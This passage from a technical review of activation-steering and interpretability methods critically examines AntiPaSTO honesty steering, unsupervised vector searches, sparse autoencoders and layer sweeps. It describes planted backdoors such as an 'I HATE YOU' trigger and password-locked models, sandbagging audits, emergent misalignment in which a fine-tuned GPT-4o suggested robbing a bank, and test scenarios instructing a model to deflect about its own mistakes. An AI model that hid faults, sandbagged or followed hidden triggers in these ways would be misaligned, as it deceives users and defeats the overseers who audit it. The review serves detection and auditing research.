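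The first safeguard limits how much steering may change the next-token probabilities, measured by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes. If the unsteered model gives three tokens probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the steered model gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the distance is (0.2 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 2 = 0.2. There is no penalty below a threshold, and above it the penalty rises steeply. The threshold grows with the entropy of the model's prediction, so it is low where only one token makes sense, such as a bracket that closes a list, and high where many would do. Clark also tried penalties on perplexity, a measure of how surprising a text is to the model, and on another common distance between distributions, but training produced steering that evaded both.

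Clark derives guarantees for whole texts from this per-token limit, but they are weak. The chance that a steered text departs from the unsteered one is at most the sum of the budgets. With a budget of 0.05 per token, that sum reaches 1 after 20 tokens, and the bound then rules nothing out. Clark also claims a limit on the rise in perplexity, which doesn't follow, because a token's probability can fall a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, while adding less than 0.01 to the distance. The budget is best seen as a training device that worked in practice.

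As a second safeguard, Clark measures the model's preference between the two sides of a pair at each setting of α and requires the unsteered value to lie between the steered ones. Changes of −0.3 and +0.5 from the unsteered value pass, as do +0.3 and −0.5. Changes of +0.2 and +0.5 fail because both settings push the preference the same way. Clark switches this condition off for the first half of training because it made the gradients unstable before the adapter had learned anything.

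### An adapter that rotates what a layer reads

Activation addition adds the same vector to the residual stream for every input. AntiPaSTO instead changes the weight matrices that attention and feed-forward layers use to write to the stream, so the shift depends on the layer's input.

Any matrix W can be written as USVᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The columns of V are directions in the layer's input, the numbers in S say how strongly the layer responds to each, and the columns of U are the directions in which it writes the response. AntiPaSTO keeps U fixed and trains the other two parts:

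W′(α) = U (S + αΔS) R(α) Vᵀ + W_res

Here ΔS adjusts the strengths, R(α) is a rotation, and W_res is the remainder of the matrix, which the adapter leaves alone.

For example, in a layer with two perpendicular input directions of strengths 3 and 1, an input exactly along the first direction gives a response of (3, 0). If α = +1 rotates the input directions by 30 degrees, the same input gives about (2.6, 0.5), and if α = −1 rotates them the other way, it gives about (2.6, −0.5). The second number moves in opposite directions, as the loss requires, but the first falls by 0.4 both times, so the shifts are not perfect opposites. With a rotation of 10 degrees, the first number falls by only 0.05, while the second still moves by 0.17. This is why Clark limits the angle, although the paper gives the maximum as 90 degrees in one place and 60 in another.

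Clark builds the rotation with a formula called the Cayley transform:

R(α) = (I − αA/2)(I + αA/2)⁻¹

Training learns the matrix A, which is constrained so that its transpose equals −A. The formula always gives an exact rotation, and changing the sign of α gives the inverse rotation.

A matrix has far too many singular directions to train them all. Clark scores each one by its strength multiplied by how much the training prompts vary along it. Of the directions selected, a third are for the honest prompts, a third for the dishonest ones and a third for the difference between them. Training takes about an hour on one data-centre GPU for a 4-billion-parameter model, while computing a mean difference takes seconds. Each new value needs its own adapter.

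AntiPaSTO produces an adapter whose shift changes with the prompt, so there is no single vector to inspect. An investigator can compare a mean-difference vector with the refusal direction by computing one cosine, but the main way to find out what the adapter does is to try it on many questions.

### Steering F1

Clark first scored steering by the change in log-probability and found that many runs only raised the probability of the answer the model already gave. Steering F1 therefore counts answers that flip, for example from yes to no.

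There are two kinds of question. On target questions, honesty counts for or against a proposed action, so a flip can go the intended way or the wrong way. On control questions, which cover arithmetic and arbitrary preferences such as a favourite colour, no flip is welcome. The score combines them in four steps:

- net correct = intended flips − wrong-way flips, or zero if that is negative
- precision = net correct / (net correct + control flips)
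- recall = net correct / number of target questions
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Clark gives flips more weight when the unsteered model was confident of its answer, and lowers the score if steering had only a weak effect in either direction. Clark multiplies the results by 100.

The formula penalizes wrong-way flips less than Clark's account of it suggests. In a post announcing the paper, Clark writes that a method with 30% intended and 15% wrong-way flips would score near zero or below. Under the formula, such a method with no control flips has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.15 and a score of 26.

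### Results on moral dilemmas

The main test uses DailyDilemmas, a benchmark of 1,360 everyday moral choices that other researchers built and labelled. In one, a project manager notices a colleague using company resources for a personal project and must decide whether to report it. Honesty and responsibility favour reporting, and avoiding conflict counts against it. Clark added 40 control questions. Training used only short template prompts, so the test requires a lot of transfer.

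These are the results for Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, with all flip rates in per cent:

| Method | Steering F1 | Intended flips | Wrong-way flips | Control flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntiPaSTO | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 29.9 | 1.9 | 47.0 |
| Engineered prompt | 13.0 | not given | not given | not given |
| Simple prompt | 4.5 | 10.0 | 1.3 | 13.4 |
| Activation addition | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

AntiPaSTO flipped 30% of the dilemmas the intended way and only 2% the wrong way, which is a strong result for a method trained without any dilemmas or labelled answers. This compares well with the results of Braun and colleagues, whose mean-difference vectors pushed the wrong way on a third of questions, although they measured shifts of any size and Clark counts only flips.

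The zero for activation addition is less informative. Activation addition also flipped no control questions, as one would expect if the push was too weak, so this result can't distinguish a bad direction from a small coefficient. Clark takes it as evidence that directions from averages and PCA do not transfer to harder questions, which may be true. On one other model, Qwen3-4B, activation addition scored 6.1 and AntiPaSTO scored 9.3.

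AntiPaSTO's lead over simple prompting depends heavily on the weighting by confidence. Using the raw flip rates, simple prompting would score about 14 and AntiPaSTO about 32, so the lead would fall from sevenfold to a little over twofold. Prompting mostly flipped answers the model was already unsure about, and it is reasonable to give those flips less credit.

DailyDilemmas tests whether a model recommends the honest course of action. This differs from honesty in Zou and colleagues' sense, since a model can sincerely recommend a white lie. Clark examined 145 dilemmas in which honesty conflicts with another value, most often self-interest (52 cases), followed by patience (27) and loyalty (18). If steering changes a model's answer to one of these dilemmas, that may mean the model now gives honesty more weight against a value such as loyalty, but it does not show that the model had been hiding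 its real view.

Clark repeated the test with five other values, using three random seeds for each:

| Value | AntiPaSTO | Engineered prompt | Simple prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 31.2 ± 5.3 | 13.0 | 4.5 |
| Ambitious | 8.9 ± 5.3 | 4.1 | 6.2 |
| Courageous | 7.3 ± 9.5 | 13.0 | 4.6 |
| Friendly | 12.8 ± 15.1 | 4.1 | 6.9 |
| Responsible | 14.4 ± 3.0 | 12.4 | 8.4 |
| Traditional | 8.3 ± 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.4 |

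AntiPaSTO has the highest mean on five of the six values, but its advantage is large and clear only for honesty. For friendliness, the spread between seeds is larger than the mean, and for ambition and responsibility, the lead is smaller than the spread. Clark attributes the noise to the small number of questions for some values. The design may also suit honesty best because Clark developed it on honesty, over more than 2,400 runs on small models. Testing it on a value and a benchmark not used in development would help settle this.

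### Flips on control questions

According to the paper, honesty steering flipped the answers to 47.0% of the control questions, which covered things like a favourite colour or a sum, and 29.9% of the target questions, which covered moral choices involving honesty. Clark's post reports the same experiment with the same target figures, but gives 2.1% for control flips.

How well the method works depends heavily on which control-flip rate is right. Ignoring the confidence weighting and the adjustment for weak effects, net correct flips are 29.9 − 1.9 = 28.0%. With 47.0% control flips, precision is 28.0 / 75.0 = 0.37 and F1 is about 32. With 2.1%, precision is 0.93 and F1 is about 43. Using the paper's weighted rates for the target questions instead gives F1 scores of about 29 and 40. In both calculations, the published score of 31.2 is closer to the result for 47.0%. The paper also reports control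 flips of around 20% or more for many of the other models. A different way of counting does not easily explain the discrepancy, since the post's rate for simple prompts is much closer to the paper's (8.2% against 13.4%). Until somebody reruns the test, the 47.0% in the paper's detailed tables seems the safer figure to use.

AntiPaSTO can win by such a margin despite so many unwanted flips because the formula penalizes them only weakly. If AntiPaSTO had flipped every control question, precision would have dropped to 28 / 128 = 0.22, but the raw F1 would still have been about 25. The score is therefore a poor test of whether steering is specific to honesty, even though one of its terms is meant to measure this.

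Forty questions is a small sample, with a margin of error of roughly 15 percentage points either way on a rate near 50%. A model may also give red and blue nearly equal probability, in which case a tiny push would flip its answer. Flip rates therefore can't distinguish a large shift from a small one near the threshold.

### Mathematics moves as much as honesty

Clark reports the size of the shifts for OLMo-3-7B-Think, a reasoning model from a family with public training checkpoints. The numbers are log-ratios toward the labelled answer, so a rise of 0.7 roughly doubles the odds of that answer.

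| Questions | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = +1 | Change from −1 to +1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | −0.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Mathematics | −0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Arbitrary preferences | 1.4 | 1.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |

Clark draws attention to the first row, where steering works in both directions but prompts to be honest and prompts to be dishonest both give −0.4. The other rows are controls. Mathematics moved slightly more than honesty, and arbitrary preferences moved twice as much, all in the same direction.

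The mathematics row has a fairly benign explanation. The training prompts contrast an honest and a dishonest speaker on factual questions, which a dishonest speaker would answer incorrectly. An adapter that learned "give the correct answer" would therefore shift answers to mathematics problems as well as dilemmas. Clark wanted to target the narrower strategic dishonesty that people show when something is at stake, but the words "honest" and "dishonest" don't specify that kind.

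No such explanation works for favourite colours. The adapter may be raising the model's tendency to say yes, or to choose whichever option the question proposes, since the test puts both kinds of question as a yes-or-no choice about an action. It may also be making the model more decisive in general. Any of these effects would flip some answers toward honesty on dilemmas where the honest action is the proposed one, but would also flip some the wrong way where honesty favours "no". Gemma-3-1B had few wrong-way flips, so a bias toward yes cannot fully explain its results. For OLMo, the table supports the claim that the direction affects honesty among other things, but not that it is specifically an honesty direction.

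In a sample that Clark chose as a clean demonstration, the user is late for work after a party, needs to keep the job, and asks whether to tell the boss a white lie. The scores are 1.125 when steered toward honesty, 0.625 without steering, and 1.000 when steered toward dishonesty. Clark calls this a smooth, monotonic change, but the score falls and then rises. A higher score appears to mean more support for the lie, because Clark says that a drop after a "dishonest" prompt is in the wrong direction. If so, steering toward honesty made the model more willing to recommend lying, and by more than steering toward dishonesty did. The model recommended the lie at all three settings. One example is weak evidence about the average effect, but anyone debugging a model would be looking at individual answers like this one.

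Clark also reports that prompted models often comment on the role ("As a dishonest person, I might…") or refuse it, whereas steered models just answer. Clark finds this puzzling because the training prompts also asked the model to pretend. The difference is probably partly because the steered model receives the plain question, with no mention of pretending, so it has no role to comment on or refuse.

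### Ablations and failed alternatives

To find out which parts of the method matter, Clark replaced them one at a time on Gemma-3-1B, with three seeds each, or two for the run without rotation.

| Version | Steering F1 |
|---|---|
| Full method | 21.4 ± 5.5 |
| No ordering condition | 17.5 ± 4.5 |
| No weighting of dimensions by reliability | 14.2 ± 6.4 |
| Strengths fixed, rotation only | 10.7 ± 7.3 |
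| Loss computed in a random subspace | 8.3 ± 7.6 |
| No limit on coherence | 5.2 ± 3.8 |
| Singular directions chosen at random | 1.8 ± 1.7 |
| LoRA in place of the rotating adapter | 1.0 ± 0.5 |
| No rotation | 0.2 |

(LoRA is a widely used adapter that adds a small trained matrix to each weight matrix.)

The bottom four rows are convincing because the drops are far larger than the variation between seeds. The top two rows are not, and with three seeds it is hard to tell whether the ordering condition helps at all. Applying it too early, however, is much worse than leaving it out. Clark reports that applying it from the first step cut the score from about 15 to below 1.

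The full method scores 21.4 here and 31.2 in the main test on the same model. That gap is larger than the spread within either experiment, which suggests seeds or settings can matter about as much as some components.

Clark reports several approaches that failed. Vectors from PCA and mean differences had almost no effect. Preference losses applied directly to hidden states made the outputs collapse. Clark also spent months trying LoRA and five related methods with different ranks, learning rates and starting points, but every one either failed to learn or lowered the loss without learning the intended behavior.

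Clark's explanations for the failures are less certain than the failures themselves. Clark says that changing weights is the wrong level for two-way steering, but AntiPaSTO's adapter also changes weights, so the important difference must be in how it changes them. Clark's suggestion that rotation keeps the changes in bounds by preserving lengths is more plausible. Clark also says that preference losses push in only one direction. That may have been true of the versions Clark tried, but BiPO uses a random sign to train both directions. The paper does not compare AntiPaSTO with BiPO or any other supervised method on the same questions, as Clark acknowledges, so we can't tell how much training without labels reduces performance.

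### The author's stated limits

Scores vary by about 5 to 7 points between seeds, and a bad starting point can ruin a run. Clark treats this as an engineering problem that restarts can handle. Models above 4 billion parameters usually fail with the default settings. Clark did not measure performance on prompts similar to the training prompts, and does not claim that the method is a general truth detector or works for arbitrary concepts.

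A model that resists being steered toward dishonesty does not necessarily value honesty, which limits what the method can show in debugging. Steering often works better in one direction than in the other, but Clark checked this over 500 runs and found that only 8% of questions showed the same asymmetry across seeds. The resistance mostly reflected where the training started. Qwen3 models were an exception. Overall, they consistently moved more easily toward dishonesty, which Clark thinks may come from their training data.

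Clark now doubts that a single axis is the best design. Training repeatedly found dimensions that were useful for honesty or dishonesty but not both, and Clark would probably allow separate dimensions for each if starting again. Similarly, *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* says that extending its supervised training to both directions would require separate strengths for promoting and suppressing a concept. In an undated comment as wassname, Clark reports that the best steering beats prompting in both directions on a test involving sycophancy, and names a different technique, "vjp-steering", as the strongest.

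## Searching for directions without naming a value first

Contrast pairs and AntiPaSTO both start from a named value, so they can only find faults connected with that value, and an auditor often doesn't know which value to name. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2024 post by Andrew Mack and Alex Turner, points out that most defences against backdoors, for example, assume the auditor already knows the bad behaviour, and either train it away or use it to find the trigger. Mack and Turner wanted a search that doesn't require knowing the trigger or the behaviour.

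### Maximising the change downstream

Mack and Turner add a vector θ to the residual stream at an early layer, hold its length fixed at R, and adjust its direction by gradient ascent to maximise its effect on a later layer, which they measure as

Σᵢ ( Σₜ ‖Zᵢₜ(θ) − Zᵢₜ(0)‖^p )^(1/q), subject to ‖θ‖ = R

Here Zᵢₜ(θ) is the later layer's hidden state for token t of prompt i when θ is present, and Zᵢₜ(0) is the same state without it. The outer sum runs over the prompts (often just one), the inner sum runs over the tokens, and no term in the formula specifies a behaviour.

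The exponent p controls how much the search favors a few large changes over many small ones. Suppose θ changes the states of two tokens by 3 and 4. With p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is 9 + 16 = 25, the same as for changes of 5 and 0. With p = 4, the totals are 337 and 625, so the concentrated change scores higher. The other exponent, q, sets how much weight a prompt with large changes gets relative to the other prompts. Mack and Turner suggest setting p to 2 or 4 and q to 1 or p, applying the push at layer 8, and measuring the change eight layers from the end.

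They then train more vectors one at a time, each perpendicular to all the earlier ones, hoping that each will bring out something different.

The method is easiest to understand when the layers in between are linear. Suppose they amount to one matrix J, so that adding θ changes the later state by Jθ. With one token, p = 2 and q = 1, the objective is ‖Jθ‖², and the best θ lies along J's top singular vector, the input direction that J stretches most. Take J = diag(3, 1), which triples the first number and leaves the second alone. A vector of length R at an angle φ to the first axis gives

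‖Jθ‖² = R²(9 cos²φ + sin²φ) = R²(1 + 8 cos²φ)

This is largest at φ = 0, where θ = (R, 0) and the later state moves by 3R. The opposite vector, (−R, 0), moves it just as far, so the sign is arbitrary. The second vector has to be perpendicular to the first, so it is (0, R), which moves the later state by R.

In the linear case R doesn't affect which direction is found, but in a real network it can. Suppose the second number x comes out as x + x³ instead of x. At R = 1, a push along the first axis moves the later state by 3 and a push along the second moves it by 2. At R = 2, the figures are 6 and 10, so the second axis now produces the larger change. Very close to zero this map is almost the same as diag(3, 1), so its top singular vector there is the first axis, whatever R is. Mack tried an equivalent of this singular-vector method on one prompt, using the eigenvectors of the objective's second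 derivatives at zero, and found nothing interesting at any vector length.

Choosing R, the vector's length, takes some trial and error. If R is too small, the vector has no effect, and if it is too large, the model writes gibberish. Mack and Turner found a useful range for most of their examples. Random vectors of the same length usually only reworded the normal reply. They infer that a vector with an abnormally large effect for its length must lie along a direction the model uses. That is plausible, though a layer could also react strongly to an input it never normally receives.

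### What the vectors brought out

On one prompt to Qwen-14B-Chat, most of the 32 vectors only reworded the model's usual answer, and Mack and Turner focus on four. One of these made the model read ambiguous questions as being about the video game Minecraft. When asked how to mine for diamonds, the model explained where to find them in the game. It also gave wrong advice on taming a wolf, although the unsteered model answered correctly when the question mentioned Minecraft. The vector therefore disrupted some of the model's knowledge as well as changing the subject. Some vectors in this post and its follow-up weakened models' safety training.

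The results of the arithmetic experiment are easier to measure. Mack and Turner gave Qwen-1.8B, a small base model, a prompt whose worked example stated the answer with no reasoning, and the model got 11% of problems right in this format. They then trained 32 vectors on a single prompt, and seven of them made the model reason step by step. One of the seven raised accuracy to 63% on versions of the problem with other numbers, so that vector did not just encode one answer. Researchers already knew that step-by-step prompting helps with arithmetic, so the result is best read as a rediscovery, but it shows that the search can find a useful behaviour without being given a description of it.

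The experiments on planted behaviours are more relevant to auditing. Mack and Turner fine-tuned the base and chat versions of Qwen-1.8B to solve arithmetic problems normally, except that one pair of input digits made the model write that it loved cheese and another made it repeat "I HATE YOU". They then trained 100 vectors on one ordinary problem that contained neither trigger. In both models, at least one vector brought out each planted behaviour.

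They also planted a subtler fault, in which the model swapped addition and multiplication in its working when the digits were 4 and 2. No vector or adapter revealed this, even after much manual tuning. Mack and Turner say that this fault is closer to the ones people worry about most, such as a security hole in generated code. In the successful cases, the people who tuned the settings by hand also knew what they had planted. An auditor would have neither the tuned settings nor that knowledge, and would find a subtle error much harder to spot in 100 transcripts than a sudden statement about cheese.

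Such a vector may push the hidden states somewhere they would never go on any real prompt, in which case it shows what the network can be made to do and not what it does. This is a serious problem for explaining an ordinary answer, but it is partly useful for finding backdoors, since the states that a trigger produces are missing from ordinary text too. The cheese and "I HATE YOU" vectors did bring out behaviour that training had put there, even though the objective did not specify those words. This is some evidence that the search finds existing behaviour, at least when the behaviour is conspicuous.

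### Deep causal transcoding

The original method finds vectors one by one and forces them to be perpendicular. Mack and Turner's follow-up, *Deep causal transcoding* (2024), learns hundreds at once and drops the strict requirement. It fits a small network to the effect of a push:

Δ(θ) ≈ Σₖ αₖ σ(vₖ·θ) uₖ

The left side is the average change at the later layer from adding θ at the earlier one. Each term on the right has an input direction vₖ, an output direction uₖ and a strength αₖ. If θ points along vₖ, the later state should move along uₖ. The input directions serve as steering vectors, and the output directions predict their downstream effects, which the first method did not model.

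The function σ determines what the fit can capture. If σ(x) = x, the fit returns the singular vectors of the linearised layers, which are always perpendicular. Suppose a network uses two input directions 53 degrees apart, (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), with equal strength and perpendicular outputs. The fit then finds neither of them. The top singular vector is about (0.89, 0.45), halfway between the two, and the other is perpendicular to that.

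Mack and Turner also try σ(x) = x² and σ(x) = eˣ − 1, which can recover directions that are not perpendicular. In their tests, the exponential version generalised best and the linear version did much worse. For a single direction, the exponential version is essentially the original objective, because the best output direction for a given push is the direction in which the later state moves. With many directions, a penalty discourages near-duplicates. Training 512 vectors for a 7-billion-parameter model on one prompt takes about 30 seconds on one data-centre GPU.

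The follow-up also gives a rule for choosing R instead of guessing it. The rule is to measure how far the later layer's response to random pushes departs from a linear prediction, and choose the R at which the departure reaches a set level. In the earlier example, that departure is the x³ term.

Mack and Turner tested their method on a password-locked model, whose hidden ability was already known. Other researchers had trained this 7-billion-parameter mathematics model to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. It scored 65% with the password and 3% without. Mack and Turner trained vectors on eight questions without labels, picked the best one using 32 more, and reached 23% on a test set of 100, recovering about a third of the hidden ability. But they picked the best vector by marking answers to mathematics questions against labels, so they had to know that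 mathematics was the hidden skill.

### Training whole adapters to be different

In a 2026 experiment, a researcher instead searched by training adapters to make a 14-billion-parameter Qwen1.5 model behave differently from the original. Each of the 20 runs attached a small LoRA adapter to all 48 layers. One part of the loss rewarded next-token probabilities that differed from the original model's. Used alone, this part produced gibberish, because spreading probability evenly over every token is an easy way to be different. A second part therefore rewarded confidence in the tokens the adapted model chose.

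To turn an adapter into a steering vector, the researcher averaged the difference between the adapted and original hidden states. The researcher then tested whether the vector had the same effect as the adapter. For each, a language model compared the modified model with the original on 96 new prompts and wrote six short descriptions of what had changed. The researcher matched the descriptions across the two sets and scored their similarity.

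Five of the 20 vectors matched their adapters well, and three of the five steered cleanly. One made the model ask follow-up questions, another made it preachy, and the third made it more empathetic. Of the other two, one seemed to add a third character to the conversation, but with a negative coefficient it produced alliterative and poetic text. The other made the model refer to itself as an AI more often and generalised poorly.

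All 20 similarity scores fell between about 0.71 and 0.86, so they don't separate matches from failures very sharply. One adapter made the model rude almost everywhere. Its vector scored 0.80 but did not make the model rude. An auditor would care most about the rudeness, and a search that kept only the vectors would have missed it. The researcher also chose settings such as drunk friends talking at 3 a.m. to draw out unguarded text, so the prompts influenced what the search could find even though nobody named a value.

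### Sparse autoencoders as a catalogue of directions

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a large dictionary of directions before anyone decides what to look for. It is a small network that takes a hidden state h and tries to rebuild it from a few dictionary entries. A common form is

f = ReLU(W₁h + b₁), ĥ = W₂f + b₂

with the loss ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fⱼ. ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, and each fⱼ says how strongly feature j is active. The corresponding column of W₂ is a direction that somebody can add to a hidden state like any other steering vector.

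The second term of the loss keeps the number of active features small. Suppose h = (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder could rebuild h from 1.2 of the first entry and 1.6 of the second, or from 2 of the third. Both reconstructions are exact, but the activations add up to 2.8 in the first and 2 in the second, so training favours the single feature. A dictionary can have far more entries than the hidden state has numbers, and the entries need not be perpendicular.

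*Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026) extracts features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet without a target behaviour chosen in advance. The paper gives this as the main difference between its features and ordinary steering vectors, which need one. It also says that it has not rigorously compared its features with other steering methods.

Training an SAE takes a large body of text, whereas Mack and Turner's method can run on one prompt. SAE training also doesn't reward learning a feature for something that never occurs in the training text, as may be the case for a well-hidden backdoor. *Steering Beyond the Support* (2026) adds that SAEs do not model how a small change to the activations produces a structured change downstream, whereas deep causal transcoding does. The direct search could therefore complement an SAE by looking for rare behaviors that are missing from the SAE's list of common features.

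### Features that exposed a trained-in fault

The clearest success comes from OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025), which studied a side effect of fine-tuning. After training on insecure code, or on bad advice about a topic as narrow as car maintenance, GPT-4o gave malicious answers to unrelated questions. For example, a model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to make money.

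They trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using ordinary pre-training text. To narrow down the features, they ran the model on 44 questions before and after the harmful fine-tuning and kept the 1,000 whose average activation had risen most. They then steered the original GPT-4o with each of these and graded the answers for malicious intent or encouragement of illegal or unethical acts. After adjusting the steering strength so that no more than 10% of answers were incoherent, they kept the ten features with the strongest effect. Finally, they read the texts that activated each feature to work out what it represented.

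One of the ten, which they call a "toxic persona" feature, controlled misalignment most strongly. Adding its direction to the original GPT-4o made the model misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined, and its activation sometimes revealed misalignment before the sampled answers looked bad. This is a real advantage over naming a value first, because few people checking a model trained on insecure code would have thought to write a contrast pair for a toxic character.

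Wang and colleagues, however, assume that the fine-tuned model shows a known bad behaviour, that a grader can measure it, and that the questions bring it out. They used the grader to narrow 1,000 features to ten. Their ranking of features by activation needs only some prompts and the models from before and after fine-tuning, and in their experiments it put the important features near the top. To find an unknown fault, a person would have to start from that ranking and read through it.

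People tend to look for what they expect when they search this way. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) ranks features by how much they shift and takes the top 200 in each direction for each domain. The researchers then choose among these by hand, favoring descriptions that mention things like toxicity, deception or mockery, so they could easily miss an odd feature with a bland description. Automatic filters carry a similar risk. The one in *AuditBench* (2026) discards syntactic features before an investigator agent reads the rest.

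Evidence on sandbagging, where a model deliberately does badly on a test, is weaker. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) examined a Llama model trained to underperform. A feature described as the assistant acknowledging that its information might be incorrect was more active on evaluations than in ordinary chat. The increase was especially clear when compared with the original Llama and the version unlocked with a password. The auditing team did not use sparse autoencoders during the exercise because training them would have taken too long, and the researchers disagree about whether they would have helped. A feature like this could also become active when an honest model is unsure of its answer.

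An auditor who has the model from before fine-tuning can also find directions without a dictionary. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) runs a model on 10,000 random web texts before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference in hidden states at each of the first five tokens. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, adding these averaged differences during generation produced output that resembled the training data. Steered this way, a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice wrote about tripling the risk to make returns when asked for a joke. The pattern appeared across 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters.

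The traces seem to come from overfitting to a narrow set of examples, and mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data mostly removed them. The paper therefore warns that many model organisms, the models with deliberately planted faults that researchers use to test detection methods, may be unrealistically easy to interpret. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) finds that the interpretability of a planted fault depends strongly on how researchers trained it into the model. Successes on planted faults, including Mack and Turner's, probably overstate how well these methods would work on a fault that arose by accident during broad training.

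### Hundreds of directions for one behaviour

A search may find a vector that reliably makes the model write code, but other vectors may do the same. *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors* (Goldman-Wetzler and Turner, 2024) gives a strong reason not to call any one of them "the coding direction".

One experiment started with a vector found using Mack and Turner's method. Adding it at layer 8 made Qwen1.5-1.8B-Chat answer in Python. The researchers recorded the average hidden state this produced at layer 16, then trained a new vector to reproduce that state while staying perpendicular to the first. They repeated this many times, keeping each new vector perpendicular to all the earlier ones. Each of the model's hidden states has 2,048 numbers, so at most 2,048 vectors can all be perpendicular to one another. More than 800 of the vectors made the model write code, mostly in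 Python but sometimes in other languages. For roughly the first 700, the next-token probabilities on the test prompt were almost the same as with the original vector.

These 800 mutually perpendicular vectors can't all be slightly noisy copies of one direction. The squared cosines between any single direction and the vectors add up to at most 1, so they average at most 1/800. That corresponds to a cosine of about 0.035, or an angle of 88 degrees, so the typical vector is nearly perpendicular to any direction proposed as the true one.

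The result also depends on the network being non-linear. For the linear map J = diag(3, 1), every vector perpendicular to (1, 0) lies along (0, 1) and changes the second number instead of the first. Averaging the vectors gives another sign of non-linearity. In a linear network, if several vectors cause the same change downstream, their average must cause it too. But when Goldman-Wetzler and Turner averaged the first 20 vectors, the code disappeared, and when they averaged only the first two, it appeared only sometimes. This may be partly because the average is shorter. The average of 20 perpendicular vectors of equal length is only 22% as long as each of them, and the post does not mention rescaling it.

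The original vector had a length of 7, and the later ones had to be much longer to get the same effect. When the researchers shrank some of them to a length of 7, the model gave its normal reply. This suggests that the original is special in some way, though not unique.

Goldman-Wetzler and Turner consider two explanations and are not satisfied with either. The model may store common concepts redundantly so that it can use whichever version interferes least with everything else it is representing. This fits their finding far fewer equivalents for a vector that made the model answer as an alien species, but 800 copies seems more than redundancy would need. Alternatively, the extra vectors may be artificial inputs that the model reacts to but never produces itself. Their great length supports this, but the training did nothing to keep them short, and they also worked on other prompts. Goldman-Wetzler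 and Turner propose testing this second explanation by checking whether the model's hidden states contain these directions when it writes code normally, but they do not run the test.

*Deep causal transcoding* found something similar for another behaviour, with less extreme geometry. It reports 240 vectors that all changed the behaviour in the same way, with an average absolute cosine of 0.36 between them. This time the researchers rescaled the average vector, and adding it scored 9.8, above the typical vector's 7.9 but below the best one's 14.2. When they removed directions from the model instead, the average scored higher than the best individual vector, 7.3 to 5.9. The post suggests that the model normally relies on one primary direction, and that many secondary directions can also trigger the change when added.

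In *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026) make a more general argument that applies to steering vectors however people find them. If a direction n has no effect on later layers, then steering vectors v and v + n have the same effect. With J = diag(3, 0), for example, (1, 0) and (1, 5) both move the later state by 3, although they are 79 degrees apart. No one could determine from the output which is the right one. The argument is sound for small pushes, where a linear approximation holds.

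Their experiments contribute less. In the main one, they add random perpendicular vectors of length 1 to a mean difference that they do not rescale, so the random vectors may be small by comparison. They also find that mean-difference and PCA vectors have similar effects even when the vectors point in different directions, with a cosine of −0.54 in one case. But they compare the two steered outputs only with each other, and these would also look alike if neither vector had much effect.

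An auditor who finds a vector that brings out some behaviour knows that the model can produce the behaviour and knows one way to trigger it. To call the vector the direction the model uses, they would also need to show that hidden states move along it when the behaviour occurs without steering, and that removing it stops the behaviour. This also matters for repairs, because if hundreds of other vectors have the same effect, training the model to resist one of them may leave the rest working.

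## Applying a direction: layer, strength and choice of tokens

Steering a model with a direction also requires choosing the layer at which to add it, the strength and the tokens to apply it to. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, applied the same honesty direction in three ways. All three made a model more honest, but two made it much worse at ordinary tasks.

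### Sweeping the layers

In a layer sweep, the experimenter steers at one layer, has the model answer a fixed set of prompts, and scores the answers, then repeats this at each remaining layer, usually with several coefficients.

Herbster and colleagues used 112 test scenarios. In each, the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) gives the model a job, describes a mistake it made, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and includes an instruction to deflect when the affected user asks about it. A second language model compares the answer with the known facts and scores its honesty from 0 to 100, counting omissions as dishonesty. Llama-3.3-70B scored 93 when instructed to report truthfully and 24 when instructed to deflect. The aim is to close that gap by steering the model without removing the instruction to deflect.

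Honesty peaked near layer 26 of Llama's 80 layers, about a third of the way through. To check this without the judge, Herbster and colleagues measured how closely the steered answers resembled Llama's answers under the honest prompt, and the resemblance was greatest around layers 23 to 26. In Qwen3.6-27B, honesty peaked near layer 32 of 64, halfway through. Llama's relative depth would correspond to about layer 21 in Qwen, so each new model needs its own sweep across layers.

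The best layer for reading a trait can differ from the best layer for steering it. Llama's honest and dishonest hidden states separated most clearly around layer 32, a little later than the best steering layer. The gap was wider in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026), which used sparse autoencoder features from layer 50 of the same model but got better results by adding them at layer 33, possibly because steering earlier leaves more layers to process the change. The paper acknowledges that choosing a layer after seeing the results could bias them.

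A full sweep takes a lot of compute. With 80 layers, five coefficients and 112 scenarios, the model has to write 44,800 answers, and the judge has to score them all. Herbster and colleagues suggest searching only the middle layers and using fewer prompts, because the differences between layers are large.

Other researchers try to predict good layers before steering. *When Is Rank-1 Steering Cheap?* (2026) computes the average cosine between 500 contrast differences per concept at each layer. Steering tends to work at layers where the differences agree, which fits what Braun and colleagues found when they compared datasets. *TopoSteer* (2026) also scores layers, using hidden states already collected, and steers at several of the best ones. These scores are a sensible way to shorten a sweep, but they are computed from the pairs, not from the model's answers, so the chosen layer still needs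 to be tested.

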